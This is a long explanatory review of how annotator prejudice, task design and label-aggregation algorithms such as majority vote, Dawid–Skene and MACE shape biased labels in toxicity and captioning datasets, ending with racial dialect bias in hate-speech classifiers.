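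Parmar and colleagues studied how examples in the instructions narrow annotators' phrasing. They did not study judgments of toxicity, but examples could narrow those in a similar way. If every "toxic" example contains a slur, annotators may conclude that a post needs a slur to be toxic, and label a hostile post without one as non-toxic. The instructions would then seem to support an annotator who already saw nothing wrong with the post. The researchers recommend showing each annotator a different random selection from a large, varied pool of examples.

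### The order of the items

Annotators also compare each text with the ones before it. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets as less hateful when they followed a more hateful one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The post about number 12 would look mild after ten violent threats, and might look unpleasant after ten harmless posts. Earlier items can also have the opposite effect. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence that a low-quality item could either raise or lower the rating of the next one.

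The order of the questions also affects the labels. In the earlier experiment by Beck and his colleagues, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. Annotators also became slightly less likely to flag tweets as a task went on, perhaps because they were tired or had got used to the material.

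Beck recommends presenting items in random order. Each annotator should see a different order, since otherwise the same posts would always follow the same threats and everyone's labels would shift in the same direction. Random order is harder to combine with active learning, in which the software chooses the next items to label by how much it would learn from them.

### Rare items and hidden test questions

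Most posts on an ordinary forum are harmless, so researchers often add toxic ones to their samples. The share they choose can affect how annotators label each post. The best recent evidence comes from medical images, where experts can establish the right answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 39 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Each student worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous, and knew the share in advance. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rarer. In a second experiment, where only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

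Some of this is reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is positive after someone has examined it are:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds reflect how common positive items are, and the likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears in positive items than in negative ones. Suppose a post contains a hint that is three times as common in toxic posts as in harmless ones. If half the batch is toxic, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 3, so the post has a 75% probability of being toxic. If a tenth is toxic, the prior odds are 1/9 and the posterior odds are 1/3, so the probability is 25%. A sensible annotator would call the post toxic in the first batch and harmless in the second, so the post's label would depend partly on the other posts in the batch.

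Prejudice could affect labels through the same formula. An annotator who believes that racism has almost disappeared starts every batch with low prior odds that a post is racist, so she needs much stronger wording before she labels one that way. This is speculation, because the evidence comes from labeling blood cells, and people don't hold strong opinions about how common cancerous ones are.

Labelling companies often hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary items, to score the annotators and sometimes to decide their pay. Epping and colleagues found that these questions can also change the labels. They ran contests for 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical data. One in three images was a test question, and participants saw the correct answer after each one. In every version of the contest, 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. When 20%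 of the test images also showed cancerous cells, participants missed around 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the test images did, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

In the version with 20% cancerous test images, combined yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Asking for probabilities and correcting them statistically cut this to about 9%, with false alarms at around 3%. The correction relies on test images whose true answers are known.

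When a test question uses a disputed post, the "known" answer may be only the opinion of whoever made the dataset. Suppose a project requires annotators to get eight out of ten test questions right. Its organisers believe that a post without a slur can't be toxic, and three of the ten test posts express hostility without slurs. An annotator who labels all three toxic gets at most seven right and loses the job. Others see the "correct" answers and adapt. Agreement then rises because annotators who disagreed with the organisers have been removed or retrained, but the organisers may take it as proof that the labels are good.

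The same method could stop prejudiced annotators from ignoring a sound definition. But as Beck points out, the less freedom annotators have, the more the dataset depends on the people who commissioned it. Some checks avoid this problem by asking only questions whose answers nobody would dispute. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, screened workers with the question "Are there any humans in the image?", which detects random clicking but doesn't penalise anyone's opinion.

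### Stereotypes in text that annotators write

In some projects annotators write the data themselves, for example by describing photographs to train captioning software. Because they write freely, they can state a stereotype explicitly in the dataset, whereas in a choice between two labels a stereotype can only influence which one they pick.

The makers of Flickr8K, a collection of photographs with crowdsourced descriptions, gave workers no background information and believed that the descriptions therefore contained only what the images showed. Emiel van Miltenburg challenged this belief in 2016 after studying the larger collection Flickr30K. As Otterbacher and colleagues recount, he found that workers made guesses the images didn't support, some of them based on gender or ethnic stereotypes. The workers also tended to mention ethnicity in a way that suggested white people were the default.

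*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports similar guesses in Dutch and German. Workers often took a woman with an infant to be the mother. One German worker described two flight attendants in trouser suits as lesbians. Having several descriptions of each image makes an odd guess easier to spot, but it doesn't help when most workers make the same guess, such as that the woman is the mother.

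The photographs in these collections vary in many ways besides the people in them. Otterbacher and colleagues removed most of that variation by using 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions, all wearing the same grey T-shirt against a white background. They asked workers in the United States and India for ten words or short phrases describing the content of each image. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

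| Person in the portrait | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |
| Asian man | 58% | 51% |
| Black man | 42% | 44% |
| Black woman | 40% | 35% |
| White man | 39% | 29% |
| Latina woman | 39% | 29% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| White woman | 28% | 30% |

The clearest difference in how often workers mentioned race was for Asian people. US workers mentioned it about as often for white men as for Black men and women, which fits poorly with a simple rule that workers treat white as the default. Mentioning race isn't necessarily prejudiced, but if workers do it much more often for some groups, captioning software trained on their descriptions probably will too.

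The length of the task also mattered. Only 3–5% of workers' first tags described a person's character or emotions or passed judgment on them, but just over half of the full sets of ten included at least one such tag. Workers had apparently run out of visible things to mention and added tags such as "calm" or "diligent". Asking for fewer tags would have kept many of these guesses out of the data. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) points out another weakness. Workers usually don't know what the descriptions are for, and someone writing for a blind reader might include different details from someone writing for a search engine.

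Showing workers what others supposedly wrote can make their own descriptions more biased. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) had white Mechanical Turk workers describe photographs of bartenders, firefighters and police officers. Some workers also saw three "popular tags" ("smile", "strong" and "clever"), which Otterbacher had made up and used for every photograph. These workers were less likely to describe the character or mood of female bartenders and firefighters than of male ones, with odds ratios of 0.70 and 0.68 (1 would mean no difference). Among workers who saw no tags, the difference was not significant.

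Each combination of job, race and gender had a single photograph, so the gaps may partly reflect one person's pose or smile. The photographs were the same with and without the tags, which makes comparing the two conditions more informative. But a significant result in one condition and not in the other doesn't prove that the tags caused the difference.

Stereotypes also enter datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, researchers showed workers a photograph's caption without the photograph. Workers then wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the sentence that might be true, workers had to invent a detail, and stereotypes come to mind quickly. A worker who reads that a woman is holding a bag is more likely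 to write that the woman has been shopping for shoes than that she is carrying a drill to a building site.

Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for such associations using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that words x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. Suppose that in 100,000 sentence pairs, 10,000 mention a woman, 1,000 mention shopping and 300 mention both. If the words were unrelated, about 100 pairs would mention both. The actual number is three times as high, so the PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Rudinger and colleagues found stereotypical associations of this kind and argue that the way researchers collected the sentences makes the corpus prone to amplifying them. A high PMI alone doesn't show that workers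 added the stereotype, because the original photographs may already have shown more women shopping.

Dataset makers sometimes check for stereotypes themselves. For *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (2022), crowd workers wrote what they inferred from details in images. The makers closely read a random sample of 250 inferences and found that most were not directly about protected characteristics such as race. They also ran 30,000 samples through Perspective API, a toxicity detector. Such a tool is poorly suited to finding stereotypes, because a sentence like "She is the baby's mother" can rest on a stereotype without being toxic.

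### Learning the task or the annotators' habits

A few workers often write most of a dataset. If one of them tends to make the correct answer the longest, a model can score well by learning that habit instead of the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for this in three datasets written by crowd workers. They used BERT, a language model close to the best available at the time.

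They first told the model who had written each item. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on the inference dataset MNLI. A smaller gain on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, was not statistically significant. Knowing who wrote a science question shouldn't help anyone answer it, so the writers' habits must have carried information about the answers.

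"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" tested whether a model could recognise from the text alone which annotator had written an example. The model identified the five most prolific CommonsenseQA annotators with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but scored below 0.5 on MNLI.

In their most important test, Geva and colleagues checked whether a model could handle items written by annotators whose work it had never seen. They held out five annotators at a time and compared the results with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the unseen annotators' items. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

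Those authors might have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers took prolific authors one at a time and moved 10–30% of the author's held-out items into the training set, while keeping that set the same size. If difficulty were the cause, accuracy on the author's remaining items should have stayed low, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had mainly lacked examples from that author. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which is far larger and less dominated by a few people.

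Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. Later models may depend less on shortcuts in the data. In 2022, Parmar and colleagues found that the language model T5 scored about 7% lower on items that lacked the pattern in the annotators' instructions than on items that had it, but a larger version of T5 scored only about 3% lower. Both models are very small by current standards.

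The habits in these tests may have nothing to do with prejudice. A preference for long answers, for example, expresses no attitude towards anyone. The method can detect a stereotype if one annotator uses it much more than the others, but can't distinguish the stereotype from any other habit. It also misses whatever the annotators have in common, such as patterns copied from the same instructions or the assumption that a woman holding a baby is its mother.

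## How combining labels can hide a shared prejudice

Researchers collect several labels for each text so that the other annotators can outvote one person's mistake. This works well when annotators make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same mistake, it wins the vote and becomes the gold label.

### Majority vote

Suppose five annotators each mislabel 30% of posts, and one annotator's slip has no bearing on anyone else's. The majority is wrong when at least three of them slip on the same post. The probability of that is:

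10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

A majority vote of five annotators makes about half as many errors as one annotator alone, and a vote of 25 would be wrong on only 2% of posts. This is an example of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to majority votes between two options and assumes competence and independence, meaning that each voter is right more often than not and that their errors are unrelated.

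A prejudice can break the competence assumption for one kind of post. Take hostile posts without slurs, like the one about number 12, and assume for the sake of the arithmetic that they are toxic under the project's definition. 60% of the annotators in the pool share a prejudice against the group and mislabel such posts with probability 0.8. The other 40% mislabel them with probability 0.1. An annotator picked at random is then wrong with probability:

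0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

When annotators are picked this way, hiring more of them makes the labels worse. A majority of five is wrong about 54% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is wrong about 90% of the time.

The result depends heavily on what share of the pool is prejudiced. If half of the annotators are prejudiced instead of 60%, the average error rate falls to 0.45, and a majority vote of 1,001 annotators is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But few projects can pay for 1,001 labels per post, and a majority vote of five would still be wrong 41% of the time. Larger crowds stop helping when about 57% of the pool is prejudiced.

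Overall accuracy can still look fine. If these posts make up a tenth of the dataset and each annotator mislabels a random 10% of the other posts, a majority vote of five annotators from the 60% pool gives the correct gold label for 94% of all posts, but nearly nine-tenths of the errors fall on these posts.

Voting can also magnify a small difference in how annotators treat two groups. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the gap that majority vote can produce between groups. When all the annotators lean the same way, this limit grows with the square root of their number until it reaches the maximum possible gap. For example, suppose each annotator independently flags any comment about one group with probability 0.6 and any comment about another with probability 0.5. The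 gap is 10 percentage points for a single annotator, 18 for a majority vote of five annotators, and 35 for a majority vote of 25.

Singer and colleagues also prove that as the crowd grows, the gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true labels, provided that enough annotators are competent on every kind of item. This requirement is strict. If competent annotators are right at least 70% of the time and the rest might always be wrong, more than 71% of the crowd must be competent.

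Evidence from real datasets is less clear-cut. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied a collection of sexist posts that three trained annotators had sorted into fine-grained categories. Five harder-to-spot categories, including backhanded compliments and threats, made up 10.9% of the labels under majority vote and 12.0% when an expert decided. The share of threats nearly doubled, from 0.9% to 1.8%, but the share of dehumanising posts fell slightly. The researchers also tried using the label that the fewest annotators had chosen, which raised the five categories' share to 26.1%. That rule favours rare categories by design, so the increase doesn't show that the majority had overlooked so many. The researchers also didn't measure the annotators' attitudes, so the differences may not have come from prejudice.

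### Why agreement is no defence

Suppose two annotators who share a prejudice label 100 posts, of which 50 are harmless, 30 contain slurs and 20 are hostile without slurs. Both label only the 30 posts with slurs as toxic. They agree on every post, so their kappa is 1, although both have mislabelled the 20 hostile posts without slurs.

A third annotator labels all 100 posts correctly. She agrees with each of the others on 80 posts and would agree on 50 by chance, so her kappa with either of them is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A project manager who looked only at these scores would conclude that she was the unreliable annotator. Dismissing her would raise the average kappa from 0.73 to 1 and remove the only correct labels for the 20 posts that the others mislabeled.

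*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) points out that removing the annotator who agrees least with the others always improves the agreement score, regardless of the quality of that person's work. There is also no natural point at which to stop removing people until only one annotator is left.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for errors that annotators make for the same reason. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme example of two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two labels and so have a chance-corrected agreement of 100%. The shared reason can be something other than prejudice. In one project that Carpenter or Passonneau worked on, annotators marking names in texts tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise ones, so their agreement overstated their accuracy.

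People who don't read the texts can also agree with the majority. *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) examined 159,686 Wikipedia comments with about ten labels each. Most of the suspected spammers always chose the same non-toxic answer, and they agreed closely with the majority because most comments were harmless. After the researchers removed 50 suspected spammers, only 0.09% of the remaining annotators agreed with the majority every time. Such a low figure is not very surprising, since annotators labelled about 370 comments each on average and almost anyone would differ from the majority at least once.

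### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. It would seem better to give more weight to reliable annotators, but to find out who is reliable, researchers need the correct labels, which are what they are trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way around this for errors in patient records. Their method estimates the correct answers and the error rates together. For toxic and harmless posts, it works like this:

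1. Make a first estimate of the true labels. If two out of five annotators call a post toxic, its starting probability of being toxic is 0.4.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates as if those probabilities were right. A post with probability 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a toxic post and 0.6 of a harmless one. An annotator's miss rate is the share of toxic posts that she called harmless, and her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that she called toxic. The total for toxic posts also gives an estimate of how common they are.
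3. Use the error rates to estimate the true labels again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For each post, the algorithm calculates

P(toxic) × P(label 1 | toxic) × P(label 2 | toxic) × …

where P(toxic) is the estimated share of toxic posts, and each further term is the probability that a particular annotator would give the label she gave if the post were toxic. It does the same for "harmless", then divides each result by the sum of the two.

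The method can be right to overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, adapted here to toxicity, 20% of posts are toxic. One annotator flags 75% of toxic posts but also 40% of harmless ones, and another flags 65% and 30%. A third, more accurate annotator flags 90% and 20%. Suppose the first two call a post toxic and the third calls it harmless. Multiplying the base rate by the probability of each annotator's label gives 0.00975 for toxic and 0.0768 for harmless, so the post has only an 11% chance of being toxic. The two "toxic" votes count for little because those annotators often flag harmless posts.

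Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. A shared prejudice violates this assumption, because if one annotator misses a hostile post, others who share the prejudice probably will too.

Suppose five annotators label the same 100 posts. Three share the prejudice and label only the 30 posts with slurs as toxic. The other two label every post correctly. The table shows the calculation for the 20 hostile posts without slurs.

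| Stage | Probability that the 20 posts are toxic | Miss rate of the three prejudiced annotators | False-alarm rate of the two accurate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 21% | 19% |
| After one round | 13% | 8% | 26% |
| After two rounds | 0.4% | 0.3% | 28% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Actual | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The starting probability is below one half because the accurate annotators are outnumbered. The algorithm therefore treats their flags on the 20 posts mostly as false alarms and gives their votes less weight in the next round, which makes the posts look even less toxic. It eventually assigns the wrong labels with certainty, rating the prejudiced annotators as perfectly accurate and the other two as unreliable.

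If one of the prejudiced annotators were replaced by an accurate one, the same calculation would get every label right and give the two remaining prejudiced annotators a miss rate of 40%. The algorithm would also reach the correct labels with the original five annotators if it started from a probability of 80% for the 20 posts. But under the model, the correct labels fit the data less well because they require three annotators to have made errors instead of two, and the annotators' labels alone don't show which group is right.

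Dawid–Skene is also weak against prejudice that concerns only one topic, because in its usual form it estimates a single miss rate per annotator across all topics. Suppose a tenth of toxic posts are about migrants, and an annotator catches only 20% of those but 90% of the rest. Her overall miss rate is only 17%, so her votes carry considerable weight even on posts about migrants, where she misses 80% of the toxic ones.

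The method can still be useful. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when researchers suspect that individual annotators have their own systematic biases, and notes that it does better than majority vote when annotators' error patterns differ. If one annotator out of five is prejudiced, the other four provide a sound basis for estimating that annotator's errors.

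### What MACE changes

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) mainly to deal with crowd workers who click through tasks without trying. It replaces the two error rates with a simpler account of behaviour. On each item, an annotator either tries, and then always gives the correct label, or "spams", and then picks a label out of habit, whatever the text says. MACE estimates how often each annotator tries, written θ, and how often she picks each label when she doesn't. The probability that she gives a particular label is:

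- θ + (1 − θ) × (how often she picks that label when spamming), if the label is correct
- (1 − θ) × (how often she picks that label when spamming), if it is wrong

Hovy and colleagues assume in MACE that annotators who try always get the answer right. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, but accept it because a model with too many parameters can pick up coincidental patterns. They tested MACE on three of the crowdsourced tasks from Snow and colleagues, which had expert labels and answers that a competent reader could find. Its estimates of annotators' trustworthiness correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.13 to 0.80 for Cohen's kappa. The labels it inferred were 93%, 94% and 99% correct, while those from majority vote were 90%, 93% and 99% correct.

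Prejudice fits neither of the two behaviours. A prejudiced annotator reads the post and tries to label it correctly, but its content leads her to the wrong label. MACE can represent her errors only as lapses of effort, and when most annotators share her view, it counts the labels of those who disagree as the lapses. If MACE were fitted by maximum likelihood to the five annotators in the example, it would give the three prejudiced annotators a trustworthiness of 100% and the two accurate ones about 71%.

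MACE also lets researchers leave out the items whose labels are least certain. On two of the three tasks, leaving out a quarter of the items raised accuracy to 98%. Leaving out items wouldn't help in the example, because the calculation assigns complete certainty to the labels of the 20 mislabelled posts.

### Do these algorithms produce fairer labels?

Truth discovery methods infer one correct answer from conflicting ones. *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) compared majority vote with Dawid–Skene and Learning from Crowds, a related method that also estimates separate error rates for positive and negative items. The comparison used two datasets, one of crowd workers' predictions of whether 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend within two years and one of 14,000 online comments labelled for toxicity.

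The researchers measured two gaps between social groups. The parity gap is the difference in how often items from each group get the positive label ("will reoffend" or "toxic"). The error-rate gap is based on how often positive items are correctly identified and how often negative ones are wrongly flagged. For both gaps, zero means no difference between the groups.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
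|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending: majority vote | 65.8% | 0.166 | 0.120 |
| Reoffending: Dawid–Skene | 66.3% | 0.183 | 0.136 |
| Reoffending: Learning from Crowds | 66.4% | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| Toxicity: majority vote | 92% | 0.607 | 0.016 |
| Toxicity: Dawid–Skene | 93% | 0.636 | 0.051 |
| Toxicity: Learning from Crowds | 95% | 0.640 | 0.060 |

The more sophisticated methods were slightly more accurate and had slightly larger gaps in both datasets. The differences on reoffending were tiny. Dawid–Skene was right about five more defendants out of 1,000. The study gives good reason to doubt that these algorithms remove group bias, but weaker evidence that they make it worse.

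For toxicity, majority vote had almost the same error rates for both groups, so the parity gap of 0.607 must come almost entirely from the dataset's "true" labels, in which comments from one group are labelled toxic far more often. Singer and colleagues, who used 5,000 comments from the same source, describe its parity gaps as smaller than those in their other datasets. Whether a parity gap indicates bias depends on whether the true labels are right, and for toxicity there is no outside fact, such as a new offence, to check them against.

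Lazier and colleagues also found that workers could be both accurate and unfair. Among workers who were 80–90% accurate on toxicity, the average parity gap was 0.45. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since someone who matched the true labels perfectly would reproduce the parity gap in those labels. But the average error-rate gap in this group was also large, at 0.43. Removing the workers with large gaps lowered overall accuracy and left some items with no labels.

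The count of unfair workers may be too high, however, because each worker in the reoffending data judged only 50 defendants. Suppose half of those defendants were Black and half of each group reoffended. A worker who treated both groups alike and predicted reoffending half the time would still, by chance, have a parity gap above 0.2 about 12% of the time and an error-rate gap above 0.2 about half the time.

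Classifiers trained on the combined labels were 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the true labels. Lazier and colleagues had better results with FairTD, an earlier algorithm that adjusts for workers' biases while combining their labels. They called for more methods of this kind.

Singer and colleagues answered that call with FairCrowd, which corrects the labels after any of the standard methods has estimated each item's probability of being positive. Normally an item gets the positive label if its probability is above 0.5. FairCrowd raises this threshold for one group and lowers it for the other, by just enough to bring the parity gap under a chosen limit. When applied to majority vote, it performed at least as well as FairTD wherever the researchers could compare them. On the toxicity comments it took less than two seconds, while FairTD had not finished after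 30 hours.

FairCrowd usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and equal rates are the wrong target if one group actually attracts more abuse. It also can't recover posts that a shared prejudice has hidden, because it keeps the crowd's ranking of posts within each group. If annotators see nothing wrong with slur-free hostility towards migrants, lowering the threshold for posts about migrants will first flag other posts that the crowd found more suspicious.

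### Adding group bias to the model

In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022) tried to model annotators' group bias when inferring the true labels. They began with Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks, aggression and toxicity. Native English speakers labelled 16.9% of comments toxic, while non-native speakers labelled 11.8% toxic. Women flagged more comments than men in all three datasets, although Al Kuwatly and colleagues had found no effect of annotators' gender on classifiers trained on Wikipedia personal-attack labels.

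Their model, GroupAnno, splits each annotator's rate of correct answers into parts:

annotator's rate = overall average + effects of the annotator's groups + individual effect

One such rate applies to positive items and another to negative ones. The group effects help when an annotator has labelled too few items for a reliable individual estimate. Like Dawid–Skene, the algorithm then alternates between estimating true labels and rates, but it also trains a classifier on the texts during this process.

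In simulations, majority vote recovered 73% and 75% of the true labels in two datasets. Learning from Crowds, which models individuals but not groups, recovered 91% and 92%, and GroupAnno recovered 92% and 93%. Most of the improvement over majority vote therefore came from modelling individuals. The simulated annotators also followed GroupAnno's own assumptions. On the Wikipedia data, classifiers trained with GroupAnno had F1 scores of 0.961 to 0.968, compared with 0.951 to 0.955 for majority vote.

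These results provide little evidence about shared prejudice. The Wikipedia comments had no independent true labels, so Liu and colleagues tested only on comments where more than 80% of annotators agreed, and treated the majority label as correct. This removed the comments on which a prejudice would divide annotators. If more than 80% of them shared the prejudice, the test would count their error as the right answer. GroupAnno also takes its first estimate of the true labels from the majority vote, the same starting point that led to the wrong labels from Dawid–Skene in the example.

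Another test used text from meetings, labelled according to whether it contained an exchange of information. GroupAnno inferred 82.5% of the labels correctly, barely more than the best existing methods, which got 82.3%. Only five people had labelled the data, which was too few to separate the effect of an annotator's first language from their individual habits.

### Newer models

All these methods look for one correct label per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that this is suitable when annotators disagree because someone has made an error, but not when the disagreement is itself informative. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) therefore modified MACE to infer a separate label for each group of annotators. In their model, *NUTMEG*, an annotator who tries always gives her group's label, and only departures from that label count as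 spam.

In a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth belonged to a minority that disagreed with the rest on some items. Dawid–Skene and MACE recovered the majority's labels well, but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's as disagreements became more common. NUTMEG recovered both, with somewhat lower accuracy for the minority. Its estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE's.

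The minority has to be large enough for its members to label most items. When it made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to infer its views with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels were too few. On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of how polite people from different demographic groups would find a text, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Age, gender, race and education may be poor ways to group annotators on that question, as the weak demographic effects in other studies suggest. Researchers could group annotators by measured attitudes instead. NUTMEG would then show that the groups disagree about hostile posts without slurs, but somebody would still have to decide which group's label to use.

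The same problem occurs with labels from language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would agree on a false claim. The actual rate can exceed this limit because the algorithm may count a shared error as evidence that the claim is true.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, include the possibility of a shared bias in the calculation. Suppose a label has a 60% chance of being right. There is a 20% chance that it is wrong and that reviewers share a bias which makes them approve it as readily as a correct one, and a 20% chance that it is wrong and they have no such bias. Each approval makes the last possibility less likely but doesn't help distinguish the other two. However many reviewers approve the label, the probability that it is right can't rise above 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.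 If an algorithm treated the approvals as independent, its estimate would approach 100%.

JABER considers both whether a label is correct and whether its reviewers share a bias, then calculates when a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh label or an arbitrator's final decision, is worth paying for. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that estimated correctness and bias separately. Someone must specify in advance which biases might exist and how strongly they affect reviewers. An arbitrator who shares the annotators' prejudice would also confirm the wrong label.

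## From biased labels to biased classifiers: the case of African American English

A classifier learns whatever correlations exist between texts and their gold labels, including those that exist only because of how researchers chose or labelled the texts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced one such correlation from the labels to the trained model in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Unlike *Annotators with Attitudes*, which Sap also led, this study did not measure annotators' beliefs.

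They used two collections of tweets that were popular for building hate speech detectors. The Davidson dataset, which Thomas Davidson and others released in 2017, has 24,783 tweets containing terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary. Crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the Founta dataset (2018), crowd workers labelled nearly 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

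Neither dataset recorded the dialect of the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that Blodgett and others had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model learned from census data on those locations which words are typical of Black or white neighbourhoods, and it gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE or "white-aligned" English. The probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. No single word accounted for either correlation. The correlation with "hateful" in the Founta dataset was weaker, at 0.14, and fell to 0.05 when they excluded tweets containing the variant of the n-word that ends in -a, which many Black speakers use among themselves.

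### What the test score hides

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset. The Davidson classifier matched 91.4% of the gold labels in its test set. But it wrongly marked 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English. The Founta classifier wrongly marked 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive tweets in white-aligned English.

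The Davidson classifier was also more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). This is possible because hardly any of the AAE tweets had a harmless label. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) split the data in the same way and found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets as toxic. A classifier that calls almost every AAE tweet offensive will agree with nearly all these labels, and its mistakes on the few tweets labelled harmless will barely affect its accuracy.

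The 46.3% figure is the share of AAE tweets the classifier wrongly called offensive, out of those with any other gold label, including "hate speech". Xia and colleagues counted only 49 AAE test tweets with a non-toxic label, and no whole number of tweets out of 49 comes to 46.3%. The percentages in the two papers fit a total of 162 tweets, 75 of which the classifier wrongly called offensive. If those counts are right, at least 26 of the 75 had the gold label "hate speech", and the classifier's mistake on those tweets was to choose a milder label. The result doesn't show that the classifier flagged nearly half of all harmless AAE tweets. The Founta figures are better evidence, since about 29% of the AAE tweets in that test set had a non-toxic label.

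These error rates also depend on the gold labels being correct. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmless AAE tweets, and annotators have labelled 40 of them offensive. A classifier that has learned the annotators' bias and flags the same 40 tweets scores 100% with no false alarms, while one that correctly labels all 100 harmless scores 60%. Comparing error rates between dialects doesn't reveal the problem, because the 40 wrongly flagged tweets count as correct answers. Xia and colleagues therefore regard the measured false-alarm rates as lower bounds. That is probably right, because a classifier is more likely to flag the tweets that annotators mislabelled than the ones they labelled correctly.

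Someone has to check the labels using information that the original annotators did not have.

### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge a sample of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, rating whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with a note on its author's likely race. Each group gave five ratings per tweet, and the researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

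For AAE tweets, the mean rating for "offensive to anyone" was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in the group that saw a note on dialect. The share of "yes" answers was 42.5% in the control group and 33.1% in the dialect group. The note on race had about the same effect. It also lowered the mean rating for "offensive to you" from 0.33 to 0.25, but the drop for the dialect note was not statistically significant.

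Only the instructions for the two groups with notes explained that certain words, including the n-word variant and the suffix "-ass", "are considered harmless" in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may simply have applied that rule, so the experiment tested the combined effect of the dialect information and the guidance on how to use it. Each group had different workers, and the paper doesn't describe assigning them at random, although a drop of 0.11 is probably too large to come from differences between the workers alone.

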